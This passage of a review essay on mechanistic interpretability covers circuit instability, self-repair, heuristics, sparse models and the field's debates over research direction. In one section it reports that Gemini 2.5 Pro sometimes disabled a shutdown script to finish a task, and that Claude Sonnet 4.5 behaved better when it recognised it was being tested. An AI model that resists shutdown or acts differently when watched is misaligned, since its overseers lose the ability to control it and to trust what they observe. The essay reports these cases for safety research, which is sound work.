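The two 2026 papers also appear to disagree about normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much three counterweights' contributions changed and found that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the change. It couldn't have been the whole explanation, because rescaling changes the size of a contribution but can't turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one.

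Gong and colleagues froze normalisation at its values from the intact model and repeated their search for backups. About 81% of the increase in the known backups' effects remained, so normalisation accounted for roughly a fifth. The average change for the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Freezing normalisation therefore removed some of the background increase that had made other heads look like backups, which raised the AUC to 0.983.

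Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the interventions. Setting a head's output to zero removes its contribution to the residual stream, which tends to shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's signal with an opposite one, which needn't shorten the stream and can lengthen it at high doses. They acknowledge that their 4.5% figure doesn't apply to experiments that delete a component, and recommend freezing normalisation in those. The figure therefore doesn't correct Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, which also measures a different quantity, the share of a head's direct effect. All three results are compatible with normalisation being a real but secondary cause of self-repair when researchers delete heads.

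### Why training might produce redundancy

Training usually rewards a model for predicting text with all of its parts in place, so it doesn't directly reward surviving an ablation. An exception is *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, which encourages the network to spread a job over several parts. But DeepMind trained the model in the Hydra study without dropout, so redundancy must have other sources too.

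Backup heads may have functions of their own. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the IOI backup heads sometimes move names while the regular name movers are intact. Training could therefore have produced each head because it is useful in some contexts, even if it overlaps with other heads elsewhere. "Backup" would then describe what a head does on IOI prompts, and a researcher who started from a different task might label the regular name movers as the backups.

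Rushing and Nanda also discuss the broader *iterative inference hypothesis*, which holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the answer and each layer's update tends to improve it. On this view, when several heads can do the same job, the first one to detect that the job is needed does it, and its output signals to later heads that the job is done. When researchers remove the first head, the signal that the job is needed remains in the stream, and a later head does the job instead.

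Some experiments fit this hypothesis. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. In GPT-2 medium, they also added one head's output, tripled, to that head's own input. The head then contributed less, as it should if its output signals that the work is complete. But other heads contributed more when given the same treatment, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously predict.

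The hypothesis also can't cover every step of a computation. Rushing and Nanda saw no clear self-repair for induction heads or for heads that attend to the previous token, though they describe this as anecdotal. Similarly, Gong and colleagues found that removing the IOI circuit's induction heads lowered the logit difference by 1.34 and removing its S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.31, compared with only 0.28 for the name movers. Later heads can add to a draft answer, but they may have no way to reconstruct an earlier result, such as which name was repeated, if the heads that depend on it have already run.

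Components that lower the right answer's logit need a separate explanation, because they seem to make the model worse. Wang and colleagues suggested that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions. Hedging could lower the training loss over many prompts, because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. This is speculation, but if they are right, the recovery after an ablation is a side effect, since a head that reduces the model's confidence has less confidence to reduce once the name movers are gone.

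## What the evidence implies for studying general mechanisms or single behaviours

Researchers who reverse-engineer language models can look for the circuit behind a single behaviour or for general mechanisms that serve many tasks. The findings on arithmetic, prompt wording and ablation suggest an argument against each target. Each argument relies on a factual premise that fits some tasks and models much better than others.

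### The argument against circuits for single behaviours

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A circuit for a single behaviour is worth finding only if it is stable, compact, and able to predict what the model does on new wordings.
2. The circuits that researchers have found don't meet these conditions.
3. Researchers should therefore look for something else.

The conditions are reasonable for learning how a model does a task in general. They are too strict for explaining only why a model gave one particular answer, since a circuit for that prompt could be enough. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar distinction, calling an explanation of one pass through the network a "weak victory", an explanation of a whole task such as IOI a "medium victory", and a full account of the model a "strong victory". Only the last two require an account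 that covers every wording.

Whether a circuit counts as stable depends on what has to stay the same. The copying circuits found in Pythia varied even when the search was repeated on the same kind of prompt, but the connections shared by most conditions accounted for nearly all of the copying. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch *phantom specialisation*. Of the connections found in all five word-frequency conditions, 57–82% also appeared in all three repeats of the search, compared with 1–2% of those found in only one condition. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a connection that is easy to find will appear in more conditions and more repeats. But the heads already known to perform copying belonged almost entirely to the shared part, which suggests that the mechanism is stable and the variation around it is noise from the search.

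Other tasks give the argument more support. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and *entity binding*, where the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to name what is in one of the boxes. They used GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. They found a circuit for each variant and ran it on comparable variants of the same task. The table shows the number of pairs in which the circuits worked on each other's prompts.

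| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, but entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, and repeated sequences produced no failures. Some failures were large. In the Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Others may have been small, because Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than the noise from their choice of test prompts as a failure. That threshold doesn't account for instability in the circuit search, so the test can't fully separate this instability from real differences between circuits. Some variants also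 changed more than the wording, for example by adding a third person to an IOI prompt.

Circuits also vary in size. The agreement circuit that Yao's team found in Pythia-1B has 18 neurons and one attention head, few enough to describe individually. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B contain only 2.8% of the model's connections, but that is still more than 2,000 connections.

A small, faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in the Llama model, keeping 5% of its connections. The mixed circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found for each task alone. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed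 circuit shared 28% of its connections with both of these circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, and 55% with only the entity-binding circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores. The same could happen within a single task if a model handles different prompts in different ways.

The IOI circuit didn't match the model on prompts that repeat both names, while the agreement circuit carried over to most of the other sentence patterns. The most specific predictions about errors came from descriptions of a procedure. The helix account explains why GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by exactly 10, and one-digit lookahead predicts which carries a model will get wrong. A list of heads and connections can't be used to make predictions like these until someone works out what the parts compute.

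The second premise is therefore well supported for IOI in GPT-2 small and for entity binding, but much less so for copying and agreement. The argument is a good reason to stop assuming that every task has one circuit, but it doesn't show that circuits for single behaviours are the wrong target. Some behaviours seem to have fairly stable circuits, and researchers can test which ones do.

### The argument against building-block mechanisms

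Someone could argue against the other target in a similar way:

1. Looking for general mechanisms pays off only if a model has a modest number of parts that recur across tasks and combine in orderly ways.
2. Heuristic neurons are numerous and partly specific to one arithmetic operation, and components change their roles when researchers ablate others.
3. The stock of parts may therefore be too large or too poorly defined to catalogue.

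Arithmetic is a small part of what a language model can do, yet Nikankin's team kept 3,200 neurons in Llama3-8B for each operation. If every skill needed that many separate rules, we could not catalogue them all. But many neurons can be instances of one kind of mechanism. For example, ten neurons can read the same circle and peak at different digits. Nikankin's team sorted the rules into only five types. Five is probably too low a count of the distinct mechanisms, because the researchers chose the types themselves and a single type can cover dozens of rules. The true number is probably between the number of types and the number of neurons.

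The neurons are also less specialised than the argument implies. Two operations share, on average, about 70% of their important neurons, and many of the same neurons matter whether a sum appears as symbols, code or a word problem. One of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features was also active in a journal citation.

Attention heads recur across tasks too. Makou and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their heads. They also cite Dutta and colleagues (2024), who studied written-out reasoning in Llama-2 7B and found that the heads identified for inductive reasoning subtasks kept over 90% accuracy on the other subtasks, including copying and decision-making. But these studies compared whole heads, and a shared head can do a different job in each task, as the induction heads in the IOI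 circuit show.

The ablation evidence is less damaging than it first appears. If a component that seems to change roles follows the same straight-line rule on a different input, as Ahmad and colleagues propose, researchers could list the rule instead of a fixed role. But Ahmad's team measured each component on only one task. If the slope changes from task to task, a catalogue would need a separate entry for each combination of component and task, and could again become unmanageably large.

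Neuron counts are therefore a weak objection to the search for building blocks. A more serious objection is that the parts are poorly defined, because researchers can get different numbers of mechanisms depending on whether they divide a model into neurons, features or parameter components. Induction heads show that some useful building blocks exist, but they don't show how much of a model's behaviour such parts explain.

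### Which findings affect which target

The three groups of findings create different problems.

| Finding | What it undermines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Many heuristic neurons contribute to each sum | The hope that a short algorithm describes each task | Whether the rules share a common source or recur in other tasks |
| Circuits differ between prompt wordings | The idea of "the" circuit for a task | Whether the circuits use the same building blocks, and whether each covers a useful range of prompts |
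| Other components compensate after an ablation | Importance scores based on removing one component at a time | Whether the model runs a single procedure |

Heuristic neurons make it hard to explain a behaviour in a few steps. A researcher could still describe how the model adds, but might have to list hundreds of rules. For research on general building blocks, it matters more whether those rules are also useful outside arithmetic.

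Changes in wording mainly affect the search for circuits specific to one behaviour. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 copies the answer whichever name comes first, but the signals that direct its attention depend on the order. Explaining IOI therefore requires describing both arrangements, but a researcher looking for building blocks has still found a copying head that works in both.

Self-repair affects the study of both general mechanisms and single behaviours, because researchers use ablation to find the parts of each. It is mostly a measurement problem, since a model can still be running a single algorithm when a backup head repeats the name movers' step.

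### Several mechanisms working at once

Both arguments are harder to assess if a model uses several methods on the same prompt. Beckmann and Queloz think models normally do this, and describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms. Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model can keep, so memorised answers and shortcuts can survive alongside general procedures. Beckmann and Queloz compare the output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

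Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked at models more broadly than studies of single tasks do. They measured how sensitive a model's average prediction error is to changes in different parts of its weights. Changing weights that many inputs use raises the average error a lot, while changing weights that matter only in rare cases hardly affects it. Removing the rarely used weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers to factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and answers based on a supplied text. This suggests that general and narrow mechanisms are at least partly separable.

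The mechanisms can also compete. Beckmann and Queloz discuss studies of syllogisms in which researchers identified a circuit that processes logical form correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument with the premise "All vegetations are institutions" than a valid argument about fruit. Finding a general mechanism in a model therefore doesn't show that the mechanism determines the answer.

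Beckmann and Queloz conclude that good performance alone can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many shortcuts, and that this weakens the case for trusting it. They accept that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for simpler explanations. They are right about performance, but intervening on a model's parts can sometimes show which it relies on.

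Parallel computation isn't itself a sign of shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz use the five frequencies in Nanda's modular addition network to illustrate parallel mechanisms, and the same network is their main example of a network that has learned a principle.

### Does a reliable collection of rules count as an algorithm?

A bag of heuristics is an algorithm in the broad sense, since a computer could follow it, but a task algorithm also has to be compact. A table of the roughly 90,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300 would always give the right answer, yet few people would call it a method of addition. A bag of overlapping rules could be much shorter than the table, because each rule applies to many sums, but it might still be far longer than the schoolbook method.

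Another test is whether the description extends to larger problems. One commenter on the LessWrong post defined an algorithm as a finite description of a fast parallel circuit for inputs of every size. A trained network has a fixed size, so it can be at most one instance of such an algorithm. Nanda's network only adds modulo 113, but we can use its formula to build a network for another modulus. We can't use a rule for results between 150 and 180 to work out which ranges a model would need for sums in the thousands. Rules about last digits do extend to larger numbers, because the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands. So some parts of a bag of heuristics can be closer to an algorithm than others.

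Commenters also discussed an experiment in which GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is the most common in online text, so memorised rules should work best for it. A procedure that moves through the alphabet step by step should work best for small shifts. GPT-4's accuracy had a peak at 13, but it was also higher on smaller shifts than on larger ones.

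One commenter took the second pattern as evidence of a general method. The post's author replied that the model might have a heuristic for moving a letter one place and a limited ability to apply it repeatedly. But a rule applied repeatedly in a fixed order is a simple algorithm, even if the model can repeat it only a few times. A bag of heuristics in the narrow sense has no such order, because its rules only add their contributions together.

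*The Heuristics Hypothesis* uses "heuristic" more broadly, for any simple, local function that a model learns from its training data and whose output later layers can use. Each step of the proposed IOI algorithm could count as a heuristic under this definition. A model could therefore consist of heuristics and still have an algorithm for every task. Only the narrower claim, that the rules have no overall procedure or common source, conflicts with this possibility.

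Beckmann and Queloz set a different standard. They argue that a fixed procedure learned in training can amount to a form of understanding if it brings many cases under one principle, even if the model can't work out new procedures for unfamiliar problems. A collection of unrelated rules would not meet this standard, even if it reliably produced correct sums.

### Can a collection of rules explain what a model does?

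A model could lack a compact algorithm and still be explicable. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* argues that a list of heuristics is probably the easiest kind of explanation to find. The list would have to represent the computation correctly, cover all of it, include nothing unnecessary, and be understandable, probably with help from AI systems. The author suggests that one pass through a network might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, but says in a footnote that this estimate is made up. On this view, several different lists could explain the same answer, so researchers don't need to find the one true set of parts.

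The main objection is that understanding each part doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. One commenter pointed out that a computer is hard to understand even though its logic gates are easy to understand individually. The author replied that researchers probably wouldn't need to understand so many heuristics at once, and that even a long list would be clearer than the original network. This reply is plausible when most rules have similar forms and their contributions add up, but less convincing when rules feed into one another over many layers, as gates do in a computer.

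A second objection is that the hypothesis doesn't rule anything out. The author concedes that, with no limit on the number of heuristics, almost any computation could be broken down into them. Another commenter suggested making the idea testable by adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones or to have fewer than five different uses. The author preferred to wait for more experiments first. The author also warns that simple heuristics are easier to find than complex structures, so the published evidence probably overrepresents them.

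This objection matters because an explanation should be able to turn out wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* includes in its definition of the field that explanations must be falsifiable and describe causal mechanisms in the model. A list of rules can meet this standard if it specifies when each rule applies, how strongly, and what it adds to the output.

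The decision trees for OthelloGPT come close, since they could replace the neurons they described. The rule labels for Llama3-8B are less specific. They help predict which sums the model will do worse on when researchers remove a group of neurons, but they don't yet explain how it arrives at 158 instead of 157.

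## How interpretability research programmes have responded

Some researchers have responded to messy mechanisms by changing what they study or how they report it. Others are trying to train models with simpler mechanisms, and one large team has dropped complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Evidence about heuristics, prompt wording and self-repair was the main reason for only some of these decisions.

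### Making heuristics the object of study

The most direct response is to search for the heuristics themselves, as the 2024 LessWrong post on heuristics proposes. Its author worries that researchers put too much effort into finding a model's "true" features, the smallest meaningful parts of its activations. If a sparse autoencoder learns one feature for red triangles instead of separate features for redness and triangles, researchers who want the smallest parts would see this as a flaw. The author thinks the combined feature is fine as long as people can understand it, because features are useful only as the inputs and outputs of heuristics.

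The proposal would change everyday research less than this suggests. The author accepts that transcoders and automated circuit searches are reasonable tools for finding heuristics, and that research on features may even be the best way to find them. His or her main practical suggestion is to look for more efficient ways to explain a single pass through the network without first cataloguing all of the model's features.

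The proposal gives researchers something specific to look for. If a model decodes shift ciphers by moving letters one place at a time, it should have parts that turn "a" into "b" and "b" into "c", and others that chain these steps together. Messy mechanisms are the proposal's entire motivation, but the author presents the idea as untested speculation.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

If circuits differ between prompts, researchers can explain each prompt separately and look for patterns afterwards. Franco and colleagues chose this approach for the indirect object identification (IOI) task because averaging over prompts can hide such differences. Anthropic's attribution graphs also cover one prompt at a time, but it takes researchers a lot of work to sort the features in each graph into meaningful groups.

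Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to read descriptions of the features or neurons in a graph and group them. On automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those of human annotators. The method was also tested on two-step questions about capitals. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a model might first identify Texas. The method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The researchers then annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text and had a language model pick out those worth a person's attention.

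When Arora's team changed the activations of their "state" group on the Dallas prompt, the model's top answer stayed the same. Finding a group that represents the intermediate step therefore doesn't show that the answer depends on it, so labels generated automatically also need to be checked automatically. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that traces a circuit, groups its features by their effects, and uses a language model to describe the groups and verify the descriptions.

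Other systems start from a whole task. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an AI agent studies each component of a circuit on 20 prompts, and a language model then groups components with similar functions. A researcher has to supply the circuit, and if the search that produced it was unstable, the agent may give very good descriptions of a somewhat arbitrary selection of components.

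Researchers mostly justify these tools by saying that manual analysis is slow, not that mechanisms are messy. The tools could still help with messy mechanisms, because researchers could compare explanations for thousands of prompts and see whether a few procedures cover most of the prompts.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting. In this system, one part compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second part receives only this list and predicts the model's behaviour or answers questions about the model. Such an assistant might keep track of far more rules than a person could. But a correct prediction wouldn't show how the model reached its answer, since the list could include the answer.

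Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) also considers letting people question models in ordinary language, partly because neurons and learned features are often hard to interpret. It warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its internal computation, so researchers would still have to check the model's answers against that computation.

### Letting the model define the task

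Researchers normally decide for themselves which prompts belong to a task. Wu and colleagues informally describe the usual idea of a task as a set of prompts that a person could handle with one algorithm. Because they found different circuits for different templates, they propose defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit.

Under this definition, different models would have different tasks. The groups that Franco's team found would make IOI two tasks in GPT-2 small and many more in Pythia-160M.

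The definition would help anyone who alters a circuit to change a model's behaviour, because it would indicate which prompts the change should affect. Wu and colleagues suggest that how similar circuits are across templates could also be a rough measure of how far to trust such a change on new wordings.

However, they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to tell which templates use the same circuit. Overlap would be a poor test, because the copying circuits in Pythia often looked different even when they could perform each other's function. Transfer tests would be better, but circuits transferred in only one direction for most pairs of prompt variants that Rai, Geva and Yao tested, and the definition doesn't settle whether such a pair is one task or two.

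Wu and colleagues also argue that separate circuits for separate templates show that a model has redundant algorithms, and that a more intelligent model would compress them into one. This claim goes beyond their evidence, since two sets of components can carry out the same algorithm.

### Reporting circuits with error bars

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat the circuit found by a search as a statistical estimate, because it depends on the sample of prompts and the search settings as well as on the model. They point out that researchers seldom report this uncertainty and recommend repeating the search and measuring how much the results vary.

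Reporting error bars is an easy change, and researchers can adopt it whatever they think about heuristics. But it mainly addresses unstable circuit searches, and error bars can miss real differences between prompts. Suppose a connection has an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. The average over 1,000 prompts is about 0.5, with a standard error of 0.016. The estimate looks precise, but the effect isn't 0.5 on any prompt. Researchers also need to look at how effects are distributed across prompts.

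### Training models to be simpler inside

Another option is to train models that are easier to understand from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

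They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but much less strictly, so that about one in four was nonzero.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well. A circuit's parts are single neurons and channels (individual numbers that a head or layer reads or writes), and its connections are individual weights. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, replacing each value with its average over the whole training distribution.

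The circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in an ordinary, or *dense*, model that predicted code equally well. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 parts and nine connections. The model has to end the string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and does so in two steps:

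1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

This circuit implements an algorithm for the task, at least on the tested prompts. Another circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, uses a less reliable method. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head applies a threshold to that average to detect a nested list.

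In a simplified example of how this can go wrong, the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Brackets closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 (wrong) |
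| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | 2 (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and confirmed them in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Describing the mechanism, here a single compact heuristic, can therefore let researchers predict failures they might not otherwise think to test.

These are favourable examples. The team fully worked through only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each task took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit is less isolated than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the team left out of the description have another 1,217.

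Computing power is a larger obstacle. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside *bridges*, which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. The effect was weaker in a second task, on whether a line of code should end with a colon. They call these results preliminary.

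*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation based on one task may be incomplete.

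Gao and colleagues were responding mainly to *superposition*, the idea that a dense network packs the computations of a much larger, sparser network into too few neurons. This is a different problem from having many heuristics. If a model uses hundreds of unrelated rules, separating them would make each one easier to read but wouldn't turn them into one algorithm. Gao and colleagues accept that there may be no simple description of how capable models do complex tasks.

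### Do sparse models use one circuit for every wording?

Wu and colleagues tested whether sparsity also stops circuits from changing with the wording of the prompt. A model with few connections might have to use the same circuit for every template. They compared the circuits in OpenAI's sparse models for different versions of two coding tasks, closing quotation marks and choosing between "else" and "elif" (Python's "else if").

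The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. These circuits overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the circuits for the two unrelated tasks, whose overlap rose to about the same level as the overlap between templates for quotation marks. The increase therefore isn't good evidence that the model had merged several methods for one task, because it could equally mean that the model was reusing the same components for many purposes.

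Wu and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that sparse circuits are small and readable, because a model could have a separate, simple circuit for each wording. Gao's team counted individual weights, whereas Wu's method compares connections between larger components, so two circuits could share a connection but use different weights within it. Repeating the comparison at the level of weights and running each circuit on the other's prompts would help distinguish merging from reuse.

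### Google DeepMind's turn to practical goals

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are concrete tests on current models that stand in for the final goal. One such test is to give a model a hidden objective and see whether researchers who don't know the objective can discover it.

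Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without working out the circuit behind it.

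In the team's own example, the researchers didn't need access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

Messy mechanisms played a limited part in the decision. The team list self-repair among the obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, along with superposition, the approximation errors of sparse autoencoders, and the complexity of models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools. In a footnote, they say they think networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also matter for performance.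 They are willing to ignore or put limits on this tail, but say their decision didn't depend on this view. They think the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to have more impact.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team and worked on the modular addition and self-repair studies, emphasised messiness more in an interview. The forum post *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that there are too many complexities for the strong guarantees some people want.

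The team's claim that self-repair prevents researchers from getting clean information from interventions is too strong in general. Gong's and Ahmad's teams have since shown that researchers can learn a good deal about compensation by removing components together or changing them gradually. But these methods take more work, and the teams demonstrated them on small models or narrow tasks.

Practical success can also leave important questions open. Anthropic subtracted a direction to remove Claude's awareness of being tested, which might reveal how Claude would otherwise behave. But if the direction contains something related to misalignment, subtracting it could itself cause the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's researchers raise this possibility but think it unlikely in this case. Ruling it out would require knowing more about what the direction does.

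Some readers objected to the change of direction. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that asking which work will have the most impact within ten years draws people away from fundamental science. The commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from incremental work. The team agree that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but think too many researchers already do. They also concede that they are, strictly speaking, giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

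According to the post, the Anthropic team behind the Claude example combines free exploration with concrete tests, which it uses mainly to check its findings at the end.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) gives messiness as a central reason to spend less on the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly, and that scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule.

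They also argue from compression. A large model's weights can take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is closer to a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they reason, a much smaller model should have been enough. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, often the unusual cases where a model is most likely to be dangerous.

They support this with a list of methods that they consider disappointing:

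- Researchers found sentences that strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT and seemed to share a pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different dataset.
- *Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most, barely changed when researchers set some of a model's layers to random values.
- A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model uses for one task. The components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.
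- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

The Chinchilla result fits the evidence on prompt wording. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often keep working after researchers remove whole layers, and conclude that how the parts are organised matters more than the parts. They recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers find patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.

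The compression argument is convincing for a whole language model, but it doesn't show that individual tasks lack short explanations. A model could need terabytes because it does a vast number of things, each in a fairly simple way. Short explanations can also reveal unusual cases. The account of the bracket circuit fits in a few sentences, and it led Gao's team to the long lists and stray brackets that cause the model to make mistakes. Robustness to removal doesn't rule out a short explanation either, because backup heads can repeat the same step.

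Researchers can use representation engineering to show that a pattern of activity affects a model's behaviour, but to learn why, or whether the effect will hold in a new situation, they may still have to trace which parts of the model use that pattern.

### The case for continuing

Leo Gao defended complete reverse-engineering a few days after Google DeepMind's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his personal opinion, he compares this approach to using a debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. He thinks a detailed understanding is most valuable when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model might be hiding its aims. He also thinks it is more likely to carry over to future systems, because researchers who know why a safety method works can better judge when it will stop working.

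Gao argues that such research does have clear measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values an explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. They can also use stricter versions of the faithfulness tests for circuits. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far, but sees that as a reason to work towards them using weaker ones.

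As evidence of progress, Gao compares the IOI circuit, which has two dozen attention heads and unexplained MLP layers, with the new sparse circuits, which explain behaviours of "roughly similar complexity" with about six neurons and attention channels. The comparison favours the newer work because closing a quotation mark seems simpler than finding which of two names is repeated, and because Gao's team trained a new model to be interpretable while Wang's team studied an existing one. Gao acknowledges the second difference but expects the method to extend to existing models. His nearer-term goal is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

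One commenter doubted that a person could ever understand a model completely, because models absorb so much detail from the world. They had once hoped for explanations at least much more reliable than practical methods provide, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer had made them less optimistic. This objection to Gao's position depends more directly on the ablation evidence than any of the others.

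Others are also continuing with ambitious work. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, acknowledges that responses to the field range from scepticism to dismissal, but says the field's successes are increasing quickly. The company Goodfire argues in *On optimism for interpretability* that people can build frontier systems they understand. In *Intentional design*, it proposes using interpretability to steer training as it happens, so that researchers don't have to accept whatever mechanisms result.

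A mathematician who commented on Gao's post asked whether a model's behaviour might have a good explanation on every small region of its data but no single explanation that covers all of it. If the separate groups of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small turn out to be different methods, this would already be true of one simple task. Reverse-engineering a whole model would then mean finding each explanation and where it stops applying.
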